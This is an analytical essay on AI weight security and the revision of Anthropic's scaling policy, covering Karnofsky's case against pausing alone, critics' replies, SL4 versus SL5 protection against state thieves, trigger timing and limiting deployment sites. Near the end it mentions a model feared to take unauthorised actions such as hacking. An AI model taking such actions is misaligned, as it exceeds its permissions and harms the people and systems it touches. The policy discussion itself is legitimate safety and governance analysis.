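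In February 2026, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure the weights in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

Karnofsky thought it would be a mistake for a company to pause alone, because competitors would continue and governments probably wouldn't respond. He described a "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. Nine months after activating ASL-3 as a precaution, and after supporting a large laboratory trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argued that a company that paused in this situation would seem alarmist and might help its rivals raise money and recruit.

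Karnofsky also describes harm inside Anthropic. Staff working towards ASL-4 could gamble on long shots that would probably waste effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have been extremely damaging to the company, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that its models fell short. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Outsiders can't easily check that, but one would expect such pressure when a company judges its own models and would have to stop its work if one crossed a threshold.

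Karnofsky concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running five kilometres, where he does better by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 partly supports Karnofsky, but it also suggests that an achievable target can lead people to work on the wrong things. The requirement led the company to make its models much harder to jailbreak for help with weapons. It also led the company to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which he considers a reasonable use of effort. However, staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, and he worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from many ordinary weaknesses.

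Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. This fits Karnofsky's claim that a company can be more honest about its models when honesty doesn't require it to pause. The disclosure is weak evidence for that claim, because the models had improved since the promise was dropped and a company selling shares has other reasons to disclose risks.

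### What Anthropic put in its place

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Instead, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective-action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

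This is a good argument against a developer pausing on its own, but a much weaker one against a developer improving its security on its own. A developer that builds an SL4 site while continuing its research can keep up with its competitors. Other companies can learn from the result and may find it harder to claim that SL4 is impossible.

The current policy still includes the two promises to delay, which apply when Anthropic is clearly ahead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to match it, not necessarily to delay. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

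If Anthropic is in a close race with careless competitors, the policy lets it continue with high-risk models instead of pausing, partly on the grounds that others impose similar risks anyway. Anthropic would then have to publish a report that compares it with its competitors, describes what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, and explains any benefits of continuing. If the comparison played a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report.

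Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of goals that it considers ambitious but achievable. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of them on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with outsiders who are rewarded for finding them. This is mildly encouraging for Karnofsky's approach, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result. It is weak evidence about weight security, where the matching goal is to carry out research projects rather than to reach SL4.

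### What the critics say

Karnofsky's critics reply that a threshold is useful only if the company honors it even when it would rather not. One commenter compared the old promise to pause with nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after a nuclear attack may achieve nothing, but a believable promise to retaliate can prevent the attack. Similarly, a firm promise to pause might have discouraged the race that later made pausing look foolish.

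The comparison is weaker than it appears because retaliation hurts the attacker, while a pause mainly hurts the company that pauses. A competitor that wants to overtake Anthropic has no reason to fear that Anthropic will stop. A promise to pause could influence other companies only if they wanted to slow down too, or if governments took it as a serious warning.

Another commenter makes the stronger objection that if fear of a pause pressures a company to understate danger, there is reason to doubt that it can govern itself. Removing the pause, they add, leaves the company free to release dangerous models. Karnofsky answers that he was describing psychological pressure, not pressure from executives, and that such feelings don't prove a failure of governance. But the company's financial interest in continuing remains after it changes its policy. Outside evaluators with the power to declare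 a threshold crossed would address the problem more directly than a weaker rule.

The old promise may also have misled people outside the company. A commenter with an amateur background in computer security recalls telling Anthropic employees that protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable, and that the company would change the requirement before it had to meet it. Employees dismissed the warning. People who wanted the US to beat China assumed that Anthropic's weights would be safe because the company had committed to protecting them. A trigger with a requirement that developers cannot meet can therefore do harm before anyone crosses it, by making a race look safer than it is.

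thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, but argues that people had made important decisions based on the old promises. Breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. In a second post about the policy, thezvi says that nothing in it is really a commitment, and cites Peter Wildeford's test of whether it works. If Anthropic doesn't meet its own industry-wide recommendations even while it is ahead, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed. Since November this test has become more pressing, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic believes it has a clear lead.

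Critics also worry that dropping the promise reduces pressure on governments to help. Karnofsky accepts that regulators might dismiss the recommendations as empty talk, since Anthropic doesn't plan to follow all of them on its own. One reply compared Anthropic's position to preaching veganism without being a vegan. Regulators might instead conclude that companies can't keep the risk low without regulation, and Karnofsky thinks both conclusions are mostly true.

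A further objection is that when a company replaces a promise with a goal, it also reduces what existing laws can hold it to. As another commenter points out, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to have safety frameworks and follow them. Such laws may even encourage companies to promise less. Regulators could avoid this by setting minimum requirements themselves.

President Trump ordered his security programme four months after Anthropic changed its policy, so some government help has arrived without the promise. This counts against the strongest form of the critics' argument. But the programme is voluntary, so a company can decline the help no matter how dangerous its models become.

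### Why SL4, if the attackers are top-tier states?

For automated research, Anthropic wants developers to guard against "top-tier states" but recommends roughly SL4. Only SL5 is meant to stop those states' top-priority operations. Thiergart and colleagues recommend preparing for SL5 for the same capability.

The simplest explanation for leaving out SL5 is that it isn't available. Karnofsky writes that if the best-resourced states made a company's weights a top target, protecting them would require extreme measures that are incompatible in the near term with developing AI quickly. This is a good reason for Anthropic not to promise SL5, but a poor one for omitting it from recommendations meant to describe what safety would take, whether or not one company could manage it.

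Another explanation is possible because Anthropic exempts states under a shared safety regime. If the most capable states joined one, SL4 might be enough. No such regime exists, so for now Anthropic's own reasoning supports SL5.

A model that could automate AI research would probably be a priority for the most capable states. If SL4 defeated a state's first attempts, the state could assign more people and money to the next one. This weakens another argument for SL4, which is that even the most capable states mostly carry out ordinary operations.

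In the example of the invented weapons-lab model, ordinary state operations still caused 100 units of expected harm at SL4, but the example left out top-priority operations (OC5). Suppose a top-priority operation would succeed 80 percent of the time against SL4, and a successful theft does 1,000 units of harm.

| Chance of a top-priority operation | Harm it adds at SL4 | Total state harm remaining at SL4 |
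|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 units | 100 units |
| 10% | 80 units | 180 units |
| 50% | 400 units | 500 units |

Moving from SL2 to SL4 would still be worthwhile because it would stop ordinary operations. But if a top-priority operation had an even chance of happening, most of the remaining danger would come from attackers that SL4 isn't meant to stop. Developers of such models should therefore treat SL4 as a stage on the way to SL5 and not assume that it protects them against top-tier states.

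### Earlier triggers and fixed dates

A developer can give itself more time by setting earlier triggers that start preparations. Anthropic's policy suggests this but doesn't define such a trigger for automated research. The longer the preparations take, the earlier the trigger must be.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous enough to need SL5 when it can complete tasks that take an expert 160 hours, or about a month of work. Suppose also that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the rate the UK's AI Security Institute estimated for hacking tasks in February 2026.

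| Time needed to put a measure in place | Length of task at which work must start |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 66 hours |
| 2 years | 4.6 hours |
| 3.5 years | 20 minutes |

A capability trigger could give enough warning for the final six-month switch to SL5 that the SL5 Task Force has in mind. But if the buildings and chips took another three years, the trigger for starting them would have to be a model that could do only work that takes an expert 20 minutes. Few companies would begin an expensive building project because of such a model, and a small error in the assumed growth rate would move the starting point by years.

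A fixed date is therefore better for the slowest measures. Developers could agree to have the buildings, chips and vetting ready by 2028 or 2029, whatever their models can do by then, and use capability thresholds to decide when to move a model in. They might pay for protection years before they needed it. But they would have less reason to deny that a model had crossed the threshold, because crossing it would mean moving the model to a site that already existed.

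### Rules for the whole field

If every developer has to meet the same requirement, none loses customers to a less careful competitor. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards is a voluntary step in this direction, but it applies only if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards. If each of three competitors independently had a 70 percent chance of having them, the chance that all three did would be only about 34 percent. Karnofsky also notes that a company can't easily tell how well its competitors protect their models. He sees Anthropic's promises as signals of its intentions rather than a solution to the race.

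A government could make the requirement binding. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a proposal made on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for new legislation that could empower a federal centre for AI standards to decide when companies must pause training. Amodei is open to limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, but prefers pauses that last until the matching safeguards exist, because they encourage companies to develop safer technology.

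Such a rule for weight security would stop American companies from gaining an advantage by neglecting security. But it would not bind Chinese companies, so the US could lose its lead during a long pause. A regulator would also have to know what is feasible. If it required SL5 in 2027, it would in effect order the whole American industry to stop.

### Help from governments

Governments can provide some things that developers can't buy. Thiergart and colleagues suggest classified contracts, shared information and new legal powers as ways to improve staff vetting. An intelligence agency may also know about attack methods that aren't public.

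Government help wouldn't remove the long wait for buildings and chips. It wouldn't guarantee SL5 either, since states regularly steal classified information from one another, as a commenter on Karnofsky's essay notes. Government help makes the most sense for vetting and intelligence, where officials have legal powers and secret information. Developers would still have to redesign their own networks and decide which staff need access to the weights.

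### Limiting where a model runs

Until stronger security is ready, a developer can keep its most dangerous model in fewer places, which helps because a thief needs only the least protected copy. One commenter suggested that systems secure enough for classified government work must also be secure enough for the weights. Another replied that Anthropic stores the same weights in many other data centres that connect to the internet.

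Suppose a state has a 3 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from any one site, and the sites are independent. The chance of at least one theft is about 46 percent a year with copies at 20 sites and about 6 percent with copies at two. The gain from using fewer sites would be smaller if the state concentrated its efforts on the two remaining sites, or if one stolen password opened all the sites.

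Limiting who may use a model has this benefit only if the developer also removes copies of the weights. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a model's release by six weeks and limited employees' use of it. According to Johnson, Amodei feared that people would misuse the model or that it would take unauthorised actions such as hacking, and he was prepared to extend the delay if the safeguards weren't good enough by January. The decision is evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a costly delay that its policy doesn't strictly require. But constructing a shielded building takes years, whereas six weeks may be enough to improve a filter.

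Developers lose the least by restricting a model to a few sites when they don't need to sell it. A popular chatbot has to run on many machines, but a model that does AI research for its own developer could run at one or two guarded sites and still provide most of its value. The site where the developer trains the model needs the same protection from the start.
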